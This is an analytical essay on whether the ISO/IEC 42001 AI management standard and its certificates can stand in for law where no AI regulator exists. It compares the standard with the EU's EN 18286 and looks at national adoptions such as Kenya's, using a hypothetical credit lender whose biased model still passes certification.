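# Can international AI management standards substitute for law where no AI regulator exists?

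## Standards, certificates and law: how they differ

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. A company that follows it sets up a system of policies, risk reviews, records and corrections for its AI, and can then pay an outside auditor to certify that the system meets the standard. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold such certificates, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Many countries have no authority with power to supervise AI, and they could adopt the standard now. There is little evidence yet from AI itself on whether the standard could substitute for law in those countries, but firms have held certificates for quality management (ISO 9001)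 and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) for much longer, and those offer a fair guide.

### Who writes standards, and who pays

A standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out requirements for a product, a service or a way of working. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. They share responsibility for information technology, so a joint committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001.

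ISO's members are 173 national standards bodies, one per country. Governments are not members in their own right, and companies and individuals cannot join. Each body publishes its country's standards and represents the country in ISO, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) in Britain, the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) in Kenya and INACAL in Peru. There are three grades of membership. Full members vote on the content of standards and may sell them and adopt them at home. Correspondent members may also sell and adopt standards, but they can only observe the voting. Subscriber members, typically from smaller economies, can follow the work but cannot vote on standards, sell them or adopt them. A small country without an AI regulator may therefore have had no vote on the standard it might now rely on.

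ISO charges its national members subscriptions in proportion to each country's national product and trade. Sales of standards bring in more than a third of the budget, which is why the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 costs money, whereas anyone can read a statute for free. The Geneva secretariat accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of international standard-setting. Organisations that manage projects or lend experts bear the rest by paying for travel and giving their staff time for the work. A company cannot join ISO, but if it can spare an engineer for committee work, it can help write the text against which auditors will later judge it.

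None of these bodies can pass a law, and ISO cannot make anyone use its standards. A standard is voluntary unless something else makes it compulsory, such as a decree or a customer's contract. ISO notes that certification is already a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. For AI, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with American guidance and EU law, describes certification as voluntary. It also says that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves it to context, contract or law to determine which AI uses count as high-risk or unacceptable. The AI Act defines those categories in the EU, but in a country with no AI law the decision is left to the firm and its customers.

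### From standard to certificate

Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) repeats the formal definition: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Accreditation is a check by an accreditation body that a certification body is competent and follows international rules.

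A hypothetical London company that sells software for ranking job applicants writes the policies and runs the risk reviews that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It then hires BSI, which both publishes Britain's standards and audits companies. If BSI's auditors are satisfied, BSI issues a certificate, typically valid for three years with a surveillance audit each year. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks BSI. CEPA reports that in January 2026, BSI became the first certification body UKAS had accredited for this standard. Accreditation bodies have an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, which replaced the IAF in that role at the start of 2026. ISO plays no part in the audits or accreditation and issues no certificates.

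Most of this is optional. A company doesn't have to seek a certificate, and a certification body doesn't have to seek accreditation. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that certification bodies follow the international rules whether or not they are accredited. ISO also cautions that a certification body without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. That is probably true, but because accreditation is optional, two certificates for the same standard can involve quite different amounts of checking. A customer who doubts a certificate should complain first to the certification body that issued it. If that fails, ISO can help the parties talk, but it doesn't guarantee a resolution or accept liability.

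The certificate attests to the management system, so a buyer of the London company's software learns that someone there assesses the risk of bias, but not whether the rankings are biased. CEPA similarly points out that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Certification can also apply to only part of a business, as it does at AWS, Google and Microsoft.

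### What a law with a regulator supplies

An AI regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information about AI systems, inspect them, and order changes or impose penalties. Whether a standard can substitute for law depends on how much of the following it can provide without a regulator.

1. Duties that bind the unwilling. A law applies to the careless firm and the dishonest one as much as to the firm that would have behaved well anyway.
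2. Power to demand information. A regulator can make a firm hand over what it would rather keep private, as when the US Federal Trade Commission in late 2025 ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers.
3. Inspection. Officials can examine a firm's systems and records on a question of their own choosing, and the firm can neither turn them away nor hire a different inspector.
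4. Penalties. Breaking the rules costs the firm something, whether a fine, an order to change the product or the suspension of a service.
5. Remedies for people harmed. The injured person can get money or a correction: under the US Take It Down Act, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains, online platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a report.

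Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, has drawn up a similar list. She asks governments for enforceable obligations, independent oversight, public disclosure, monitoring and "accessible routes for redress". The five items above only partly cover public disclosure, because a regulator may obtain information without publishing it.

Comparing the standard with an ideal law could mislead, because no country has such a law. Adams's remarks appear in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which announces the results of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a survey of 135 countries. The surveyors found evidence of implementation for only 55% of active frameworks on aspects of responsible AI, counting both laws and softer policies. In the Global South, the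 figure was 45%. Even the EU, a rich jurisdiction, has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk AI until 2027 and 2028. For a government with few inspectors and little money, the realistic alternative to a standard may be a law that takes effect late and supplies only two or three of the five things.

### What "no AI regulator" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three situations, and the gap that a standard would have to fill is different in each.

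As of 2026, Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force and no regulatory oversight of AI, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*. The Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) published a draft code of practice for AI applications in 2024 but, according to CMS, has yet to finalise it. An Artificial Intelligence Bill came before the Senate in 2026, and in July the government published a draft AI policy for comment.

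Even so, Kenya has some oversight of AI, although no authority has powers over AI as such. The *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes a Communications Authority that runs a testing scheme for AI-driven products, and a Data Protection Commissioner who oversees a law with a rule on automated decisions. That law gives Kenyans the right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine alone makes about them using their personal data. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm may therefore have a case, but a patient whose doctor relied on bad advice from a diagnostic tool probably has none under that Act if the tool handled the data lawfully.

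Other countries have an AI law but give the responsible authority little power to punish. Japan is the clearest example. Its 2025 act promotes AI research and use, assigns responsibilities to government, researchers and businesses, and creates a headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their readiness to manage AI risks, separates promotion acts that impose no legal obligations from laws that do. This seems right, because a firm cannot breach a duty that the law never created. Peru's AI law also has "promotion" in its title, and the government issued detailed regulations for it by decree in 2025.

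South Korea is harder to classify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that it was the only country in the sample to have legislated, on its own initiative, a full set of binding rules for general-purpose AI, from a definition to assessment duties. The responsible ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. But Korea's fines reach little more than $20,000, according to Comparitech's *AI legislation*, while EU fines can exceed $40 million or reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Korea therefore has legal duties and an authority to enforce them, and is weak mainly on penalties, one of the five items.

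*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which covers policy up to August 2026, classes Britain as relying on existing sectoral regulators. The United States does something similar at the federal level, alongside a growing number of state laws. The Federal Trade Commission's order to the chatbot companies shows that an older agency can apply its powers to AI even though they weren't designed for it. Such a country has no dedicated AI regulator, but in some sectors it may have all five things on the list. The gaps are in areas outside every existing agency's remit, or where an agency has the power to act but lacks the staff to use it.

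There seems to be no reliable count of countries in Kenya's position. The widest survey comes from Comparitech, a commercial website, which reviewed 178 countries in early 2026. It found 33 under comprehensive AI legislation, 27 of them through the EU's AI Act. The other 145 had no comprehensive law in force, though 47 of them were working towards national laws. The figure of 145 is an upper limit, because it includes the United States and Comparitech deliberately set aside older laws that might apply to AI. It therefore counts countries with capable existing regulators as well as countries that have next to nothing.

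The other sources do not settle how many countries have a comprehensive AI law. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2025) found such laws in three of 14 jurisdictions, too small a sample to say much about the world. IAPP's *Global AI Legislation Tracker*, from an association of privacy professionals, covers only a subset of jurisdictions by design. The Global Center on AI Governance counted 73 countries out of 135 with a national AI policy or equivalent, but a policy is not a law, and 164 of the 215 recent frameworks in its data were non-binding. The non-binding share of responsible-AI frameworks was 78% in the Global South and 42% in the Global North. These sources support only the general conclusion that most countries have no comprehensive AI law and that binding rules are scarcest in poorer ones.

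### Three answers

Some people think standards can fill the gap where no AI regulator exists. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that rigid regimes like the EU's struggle to keep pace with the technology, while standards gave his firm a structure for managing its risks. Others think standards work only alongside law. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a medical company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps with its quality management but cannot replace the independent body that assesses its product under EU rules. *Position* (2026) calls for ISO-like technical protocols in addition to legal frameworks. Still others think certificates shield firms from criticism and let governments put off legislating. This worry is close to the "ethics-washing" that the World Bank, in *Global Trends in AI Governance* (2025), lists among the limits of industry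 self-governance. The Bank classes technical standards separately, as soft law, and views them more favourably than self-governance.

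## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and what it leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same layout as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. Clauses 1 to 3 cover preliminaries such as definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements that an auditor checks. These requirements follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which a firm decides what to do, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Annex A adds 38 controls, which are more specific measures such as keeping logs or recording where data came from.

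A hypothetical lender offers small loans by phone in a country with no AI regulator. It uses a machine-learning model to score each applicant on repayment history, phone use and location, and refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. A foreign investor wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before putting money in.

### From scope to correction

Clause 4, on context and scope, requires the lender to work out which laws, contracts and outside expectations bear on its use of AI, and what its own role is. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that a firm can be the producer of an AI system, its provider, a customer for someone else's system, or several of these at once. The lender then decides which units and systems the management system will cover. It might include the scoring model and leave out the chatbot that contacts late payers. It must document this scope and relate it to its context,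 but no clause requires a firm to include its riskiest system.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top managers to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and give named people responsibility. The policy must include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements". In the EU, these include the AI Act. For the lender, they include its contracts and whatever data protection, consumer credit or discrimination law the country has, so the standard requires less in countries with fewer such laws.

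Most of the important decisions fall under clause 6, on planning. The lender first sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and their effects on the organisation, individuals and society, and compares them with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the lender chooses controls to reduce it. A designated manager approves the plan and formally accepts the remaining risk.

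The same clause requires an AI system impact assessment, which starts from the people the system could affect rather than from the lender's objectives, as the risk assessment does. The lender has to consider how a wrong refusal would affect an applicant, including when staff use the model in ways its designers could have foreseen but didn't intend. It must document the results and consider them in the risk assessment, but it largely decides whether anyone outside the firm sees them.

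A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to carry out such an assessment. It covers when in a system's life to do one, who should take part and who should approve it. It also lists what to record: the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, its data and model, where people will use it, the likely benefits and harms for each affected group, and measures to address the harms. A lender that followed it conscientiously would list market traders with irregular incomes as an affected group and ask how the model treats them. But ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance and contains no requirements for an auditor to enforce. It recommends having thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses, but leaves the organisation to set them.

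Clause 7, on support, covers competent staff, internal communication and document control. Under clause 8, on operation, the lender carries out its plans. It repeats the risk and impact assessments at intervals it has planned and when something significant changes, such as the model's training data.

Clause 9 requires three kinds of checking. The lender monitors its system, choosing what to measure, how and when. It carries out internal audits, in which its own staff or a hired consultant check whether people follow the standard and the firm's own rules. Top managers review the results at planned intervals.

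Finally, when the lender finds that it has broken a requirement, clause 10 requires it to deal with the consequences, look for the cause and stop the problem from recurring. If the lender's procedures require it to compare refusals among men and women every quarter and nobody has done so since spring, the auditor can record a failure and insist on a remedy, but the auditor has much less basis for doing so if the lender never wrote such a procedure.

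### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A groups its controls under nine objectives. The right-hand column below gives the sort of evidence that the lender might show an auditor.

| Objective | Controls | Evidence from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on AI | 3 | A signed AI policy with a review date |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A named model owner; a channel for staff to raise concerns |
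| Resources | 5 | A list of the data, tools, computers and people behind the model |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | A completed impact assessment for credit scoring |
| System life cycle | 9 | Specifications, test reports, monitoring records and logs |
| Data | 5 | Notes on where the loan records came from and how staff cleaned them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User instructions; a way for borrowers to report harm |
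| Use of AI systems | 3 | Rules for loan officers on what the score is for |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | A contract that divides duties with the data supplier |

These controls cover most of what a careful lender would want to think about. Annex B explains how to implement each control, and Annex C lists sources of risk such as model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from its training data.

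A firm doesn't have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex to check that it has overlooked nothing, then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. A hotel that buys a ready-made booking assistant, for example, has little use for controls on designing models. The standard also lets a firm leave out a control that its own risk assessment found unnecessary, provided that no outside rule requires it. In the EU, the AI Act may require such a control, but the lender's country may have no such rule.

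Many of the controls require the firm to define something and document it. A typical one, on verification and validation, requires the lender to define and document how it will test the model and to specify criteria for using those tests. The lender chooses the tests, the test data and the pass mark.

### What the text does not contain

ISO/IEC 42001 does not ban any use of AI. A firm could in principle be certified for managing a system that EU law prohibits, if it operated where no such ban applied. The standard also sets no performance thresholds, such as a maximum error rate or difference between groups. It requires the firm to have a testing procedure if the relevant control applies, but it does not prescribe a test that every model must pass.

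The standard doesn't require public reporting either. Despite its title, the "external reporting" control obliges the firm to give outsiders a way to tell the firm about harm. Other controls call for a plan to tell users about incidents and a record of what the firm must disclose and to whom. A firm with no legal or contractual duty to disclose can meet the record requirement with a very short document.

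Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides which systems are in scope, which risks are acceptable, which controls apply and what results are good enough. It must make these decisions systematically, document them and follow them. This is useful, since many firms have never listed the AI systems they use. But it differs in kind from a rule that limits what a firm may do to other people.

### How a biased model passes

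Suppose the lender trained its model mostly on past borrowers who were salaried men. Women who trade in markets repay just as reliably, but the model gives them lower scores because their income is irregular.

Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one, 8,000 of them men and 2,000 women. The model wrongly refuses 5% of the men and 20% of the women, or 400 people in each group, so the overall rate of wrongful refusal is 8%. The lender's risk criteria set the limit at 10%, so the model passes, although a creditworthy woman is four times as likely as a creditworthy man to be refused.

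When the auditor asks for documents, the lender can provide a scope statement, an AI policy, risk criteria, a risk assessment, a treatment plan and a statement of applicability. In its impact assessment, the lender mentions unfair refusals, rates the risk as low and lists a telephone line for complaints. Its test report estimates wrongful refusals at 8%, below the limit of 10%. The lender also has monitoring records, an internal audit report, minutes of a management review and a log of corrections. None of these documents is false, and the auditor can reasonably recommend certification even though the model still refuses the same women.

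The lender may not know that it is wrongly refusing people, because its loan records can't show whether those it refused would have repaid. The 8% in the test report is an estimate, and the figure the managers probably watch, the share of loans that go bad, may look excellent. No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the lender to compare wrongful refusals of men and women. To do so properly, it would have to lend to a sample of applicants below the cut-off, or estimate in some other way whether they would have repaid.

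Finding the gap wouldn't necessarily change the outcome either. The lender could record it, decide that retraining costs too much, and have a manager accept the remaining risk. A good auditor might well challenge an impact assessment that never mentions women, or an unexplained risk rating. The lender would then have to improve its reasoning, but the standard sets no maximum gap for the auditor to enforce.

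An experiment with a different system shows how much can depend on examining the model itself. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt a program that reads emotions from faces, originally part of an interactive art installation, and assessed it against a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the catalogue is a detailed questionnaire about a single AI system. They first found that the training and test data held too little information on race, age and other characteristics to judge whether the program was fair. After switching to data with enough of this information and improving the model, they reported better accuracy and fairness across groups. This was a self-assessment on two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and it didn't test what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have found. Still, the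 lender could easily have the same problem. If it never recorded applicants' sex, it can't make the comparison that would expose the bias.

Unlike the invented lender, a European lender using the same model would have a legal classification to set against a favourable measurement of its own, because the AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. In the credit-scoring example in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the institution keeps that classification on file even if its internal measurements suggest a low risk. The evidence it prepares includes bias evaluations, decision logs and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

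### Reading a real certificate

An investor or borrower normally sees only the lender's certificate, not its other documents. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company that supplies software and equipment to hearing clinics, has put its one-page certificate online.

Auditdata's certificate lists its number, the company's name and a single address in Copenhagen. It states that the company's AI management system complies with ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and that the certification body will monitor the company for as long as the certificate lasts. It also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services," so Auditdata can't use it to mark a hearing test as if an auditor had approved it.

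The scope statement is the most informative part of the certificate. It covers the use of AI to support software development and the operation and continual improvement of products, and the use of AI in consulting services and internal processes. The certificate names no AI system. The repeated word "use" suggests that the scope mainly concerns staff working with AI tools, for example to write code. It may also include AI features inside the products that clinics buy, since "operation" of products could cover them, but a clinic would have to ask to find out.

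The certificate's scope applies "in accordance with" version 02 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. That document would show which of the 38 controls Auditdata applies and why it left out any others. The certificate gives only the document's version and date, so a reader cannot tell from it which controls, if any, Auditdata excluded.

According to the certificate, the on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, the certification body made its decision a week later, and the certificate is valid until 8 April 2029. The first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. A software company can change its AI tools many times in a year, so between audits the buyer depends on the company's own monitoring. The buyer can use a code at the bottom of the certificate to check online that it is valid.

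The page contains no test results, no account of what the auditors found wrong and no description of the risks the company decided to accept. If the lender's certificate looked like this one, the investor would learn nothing about refusals among women. Nothing on the page is improper, though, and the disclaimer is more candid than some firms' press releases about their certificates.

### Why the EU had a different standard written

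The EU considered whether a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as evidence of compliance with a law. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the Act took effect in 2024. European standards bodies can adopt international standards in full and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, prefer to rely on them. The Commission still asked for a new standard because, it says, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires.

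*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), makes two main objections to existing international AI standards. Its views are not necessarily the Commission's. First, the standards tend to address risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act addresses risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Second, the standards focus mainly on organisations, while the Act regulates products and systems. The brief describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", although it grants that some clauses are worth reusing.

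A risk assessment built around the lender's objectives will give far more weight to a borrower's default than to the refusal of a creditworthy woman. The default costs the lender money, while the refusal costs it only a little lost interest, even though she may lose the stock for her market stall. ISO's vocabulary also defines risk in terms of the organisation, as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for it. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

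The contrast is a little too sharp as a description of ISO/IEC 42001 alone. Clause 6 does require the lender to consider consequences for individuals and society, and the impact assessment is almost entirely about those consequences. The JRC's objection applies more strongly to the next step, when the lender has described the harm to applicants and its own managers decide, using their own criteria, whether that harm is acceptable. Providers under the AI Act also judge the remaining risks first, but they do so against legal requirements, and a public authority can disagree with them.

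CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations that received the Commission's request, gave the work to a joint committee on AI. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that in 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". The committee also opened a project for a separate quality management standard. This became EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard to support the AI Act.

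Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July 2026 as the date of adoption and records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requests harmonised standards to support EU law, and a reference in the Official Journal gives them legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no such presumption. The postponed duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring.

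Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a management standard, and following it doesn't prove that a model is fair. Separate European standards are to cover matters such as data quality and accuracy. EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in that it is aimed at regulatory compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment in October 2025, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and a note points out that ISO 9001's concept of quality includes customers' expectations. The draft has sections on a strategy for legal compliance, monitoring systems after they reach the market and reporting serious incidents, and an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights. In slides for a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026) compared Article 17 of the Act with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 and found that neither standard supplies the compliance strategy that the Act requires.

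### Does a general standard have to be this open?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that the same text has to work for organisations of every size and sector, from a hospital to a five-person software firm, in countries with very different laws. A maximum error rate suited to credit scoring would be too strict for a film recommender and too lax for a cancer test. Any fixed list of tests would also quickly become outdated. On this view, the standard provides a method and leaves the numbers to people who know the particular use.

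Much of this is right, and the JRC concedes in its brief that even standards written for the AI Act may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It argues that such standards can still require the provider to show that the measures and thresholds it picked are appropriate to the risks to people. The lender's 10% limit would probably fail that test, because an average over all applicants can't reveal harm to one group.

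Breadth explains why a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 has no universal pass mark, but it is a less convincing defence of everything else the standard leaves out. A certified lender need not compare its errors across groups or publish a summary of its impact assessment, though firms of any size could do both in some form. EN 18286 isn't specific to any sector either, and its draft was meant for providers of any size, yet it covers the reporting of serious incidents.

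A better explanation for part of the difference is that EN 18286 is backed by a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act determines which systems are high-risk, what counts as a serious incident and which authority must receive the report. An international standard can't name an authority for countries that don't have one. A lender outside Europe could take on some of the Act's substance by following EN 18286, but it would have no regulator to send incident reports to.

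A country could also keep the international text and add to it. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, proposed that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security write a national standard that keeps the essential structure of ISO/IEC 42001 and adds the AI Act's requirements and more concrete technical controls. Germany can draw on the Act for these additions, but a country without an AI law would have to decide for itself what to add, for example that lenders must test for differences between men and women, and would need an institution able to draft the requirements.

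## How countries adopt the standard as their own

In a country without an AI regulator, the national standards body can publish the international text of ISO/IEC 42001 under a national number rather than write its own version. Australia did this with AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and Kenya with KS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Standards bodies call this national adoption. It is cheap and often quick, so more countries will probably do it, but it does not oblige anyone to follow the standard.

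### From international text to national number

Adoption normally starts in a technical committee, which the national standards body forms to cover a subject and which includes people from companies, universities and public bodies. The committee reads the international text and recommends adopting it unchanged, adopting it with modifications, or not adopting it. A public enquiry follows, in which anyone can comment by a deadline. The committee deals with the comments, a higher body approves the text, and the standards body publishes it, usually with a national prefix before the international number.

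Kenya's papers show the later stages of adoption. The Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Cover Letter for Public Review Draft Standards* (2024) set a public comment period of 8 April to 13 June 2024 for a draft AI code and provided a template for comments. The National Standards Council gives final approval and declares new Kenya Standards in the official gazette under section 9(1) of the Standards Act. It declares many standards at once, so it can hardly debate each at length. The Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 5300* (2024) takes up 27 pages and covers products from optical fibre cables to tai chi swords. Two months later, the Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 8879* (2024) declared two other international AI texts Kenya Standards, one on handling data and one on evaluating the quality of AI systems, along with standards for flavoured honey and school chalk.

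Australia and Slovenia both adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. According to its catalogue entry, Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024) "identically adopts" the ISO text. Slovenia's first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is in English under a Slovene title. It has 59 pages, compared with 51 in ISO's own edition, and its final publication stage ran from 8 to 13 October 2025.

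A country that wants to add its own requirements, as Pötsch proposed for Germany, can put them in a modified text or a national annex. Kenya already uses annexes in construction. In October 2025, the Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 15384* (2025) declared Kenyan annexes to several Eurocodes, the European standards for designing structures. The Eurocodes leave some values, such as local wind loads, for each country to set. ISO/IEC 42001 instead leaves details for each firm to decide, so a Kenyan annex that settled them would take decisions away from firms and be much more contentious to draft than one that set wind loads.

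### Why adoption costs so little

Writing a standard accounts for most of its cost, and the international committee has already done the writing. A national body that adopts the text unchanged only has to review it, hold an enquiry and add a new cover before selling it. It can also sell the text without adopting it. Bahrain's standards body, for example, sells ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) under its international number for 97.54 dinars, or about $260.

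Adoption also creates business for others. Standards Australia (2024) announced a training course along with its adoption. When Colombia adopted the standard in 2025, the law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that certification would help Colombian companies stand out in foreign markets, and offered to help them with it. Serwano, a consulting manager at BSI, argues in *The role of standards in Africa's AI strategy* that common standards would help 54 African countries work together on AI and help their start-ups compete abroad. These arguments may well be right, but neither Baker McKenzie nor Serwano offers export figures, and both have services to sell.

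Officials already know the trade argument from other fields. The Standard's *Firms told ISO standards key for global trade* describes a Kenyan event where food exporters heard that ISO's food safety standard is vital for entering tightly regulated markets in the Middle East, Europe and Asia. This is plausible for food, because an importing country can stop a shipment at the border. A credit-scoring model doesn't go through a border check, so any similar pressure on AI firms would have to come mainly from customers.

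### The trade rules behind the habit

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments another reason to use international texts. Its purpose is to stop countries from using product rules to keep out foreign goods. Article 2.4 applies to mandatory rules, which the agreement calls technical regulations. Where relevant international standards exist, "Members shall use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for" those regulations, unless the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A code of good practice in an annex sets a similar rule for bodies that write voluntary standards.

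Compliance also brings a legal advantage. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a legitimate aim such as safety and follows an international standard is "rebuttably presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to international trade". Suppose Kenya required imported AI diagnostic devices to pass a test it had designed itself. An exporting country could challenge the test, and Kenya might have to justify departing from whatever international standard existed. If Kenya had copied the international standard instead, the challenger would start at a disadvantage. A small country with few trade lawyers therefore has good reason to copy the standard.

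These rules probably help explain why countries habitually adopt international standards, more than they compel any country to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. They cover goods and how they are produced, whereas companies sell much of their AI as an online service. It is also hard to apply an agreement about products to a standard about how an organisation manages itself. The agreement doesn't require a country to have an AI standard, and it allows governments to choose something other than ISO/IEC 42001, as the EU did with EN 18286.

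### Who has adopted it

The largest group of adoptions comes from Europe. CEN approved the text without changes on 13 March 2026. The foreword to the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), required the national bodies of 34 countries to adopt it as a national standard by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards. They could reprint or endorse the text but not alter it. Slovenia, which already had its 2025 edition, published the European one in May 2026. Britain also had its own version, listed as ISO/IEC's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023).

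| Country | National version | Date | Dedicated AI regulator at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 2023 edition | No; existing sectoral regulators |
| Australia | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 16 February 2024 | No |
| Kenya | KS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Cited by April 2024 | No |
| Colombia | Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Reported September 2025 | No |
| Peru | NTP-ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | 2025 | AI law that mainly promotes the technology |
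| Slovenia | SIST ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | October 2025 | EU AI Act |
| Slovenia | SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | May 2026 | EU AI Act |
| 34 European countries, including Slovenia and the UK | National versions of EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | Due by September 2026 | EU AI Act in 27; the other seven vary |

The year in a national standard's number may not be the year the country published it. Australia kept ISO's 2023 although it published its version in 2024, while Slovenia used the year of its own publication. Kenya's number therefore doesn't show when the National Standards Council declared the standard, but the bureau was citing it under that number in April 2024, less than four months after ISO and IEC published the original.

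Countries missing from the table, such as India, China and Brazil, may also have national versions. If all 34 European bodies met their deadline, at least 38 countries have adopted the standard, and 27 of those are EU members with a binding AI law. So in most of these countries, adoption is not a response to the absence of law. The European bodies adopted the text because their membership rules required it, even though EN 18286 was forthcoming.

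Auditors can certify a company against the international text anywhere, so firms don't need a national version. For example, the Danish hearing-software company Auditdata has a certificate that cites ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and no Danish number. Colombian organisations didn't have to wait for a national version either, though Baker McKenzie's announcement could give the impression that they did.

### Kenya's own code

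Kenya also tried to write its own AI standard. The Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (2024) is numbered DKS 3007:2024, where the D stands for draft. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001, two other ISO/IEC texts, American guidance for managing AI risk, and the EU's AI Act.

The Kenyan draft opens with the same sentences as the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, and its scope reuses ISO's wording about helping an organisation to develop, provide or use AI responsibly. One important change is that the drafters call the code "a set of recommendations", whereas ISO/IEC 42001 specifies requirements that an auditor can check. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* describes the code as requiring comprehensive testing, which makes it sound stricter than its scope does.

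In places the draft is more concrete than the document it is based on. For robustness, meaning that a system keeps performing under difficult conditions, it recommends testing across many tasks before release, deliberately looking for weaknesses, and comparing results with recognised benchmarks. For reliability, it recommends using diverse and representative data and checking whether a model works on data it has not seen. It also lists the records an organisation should keep of each step. The introduction names non-representative training data as a source of ethical concern, which covers the hypothetical lender whose model had learned mostly from salaried men. But the code only makes recommendations, so the lender could continue without fixing the problem.

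The draft lists 14 organisations besides the bureau as members of the committee that prepared it. They include the Kenya Airports Authority, two universities, the national library service, several technology firms, a social enterprise society, an office under the president and a sugar company. The list does not include the Data Protection Commissioner, who oversees Kenya's rule on automated decisions, or any consumer or human rights organisation. Such groups could still comment in the public enquiry, but only after others had chosen the structure and most of the wording.

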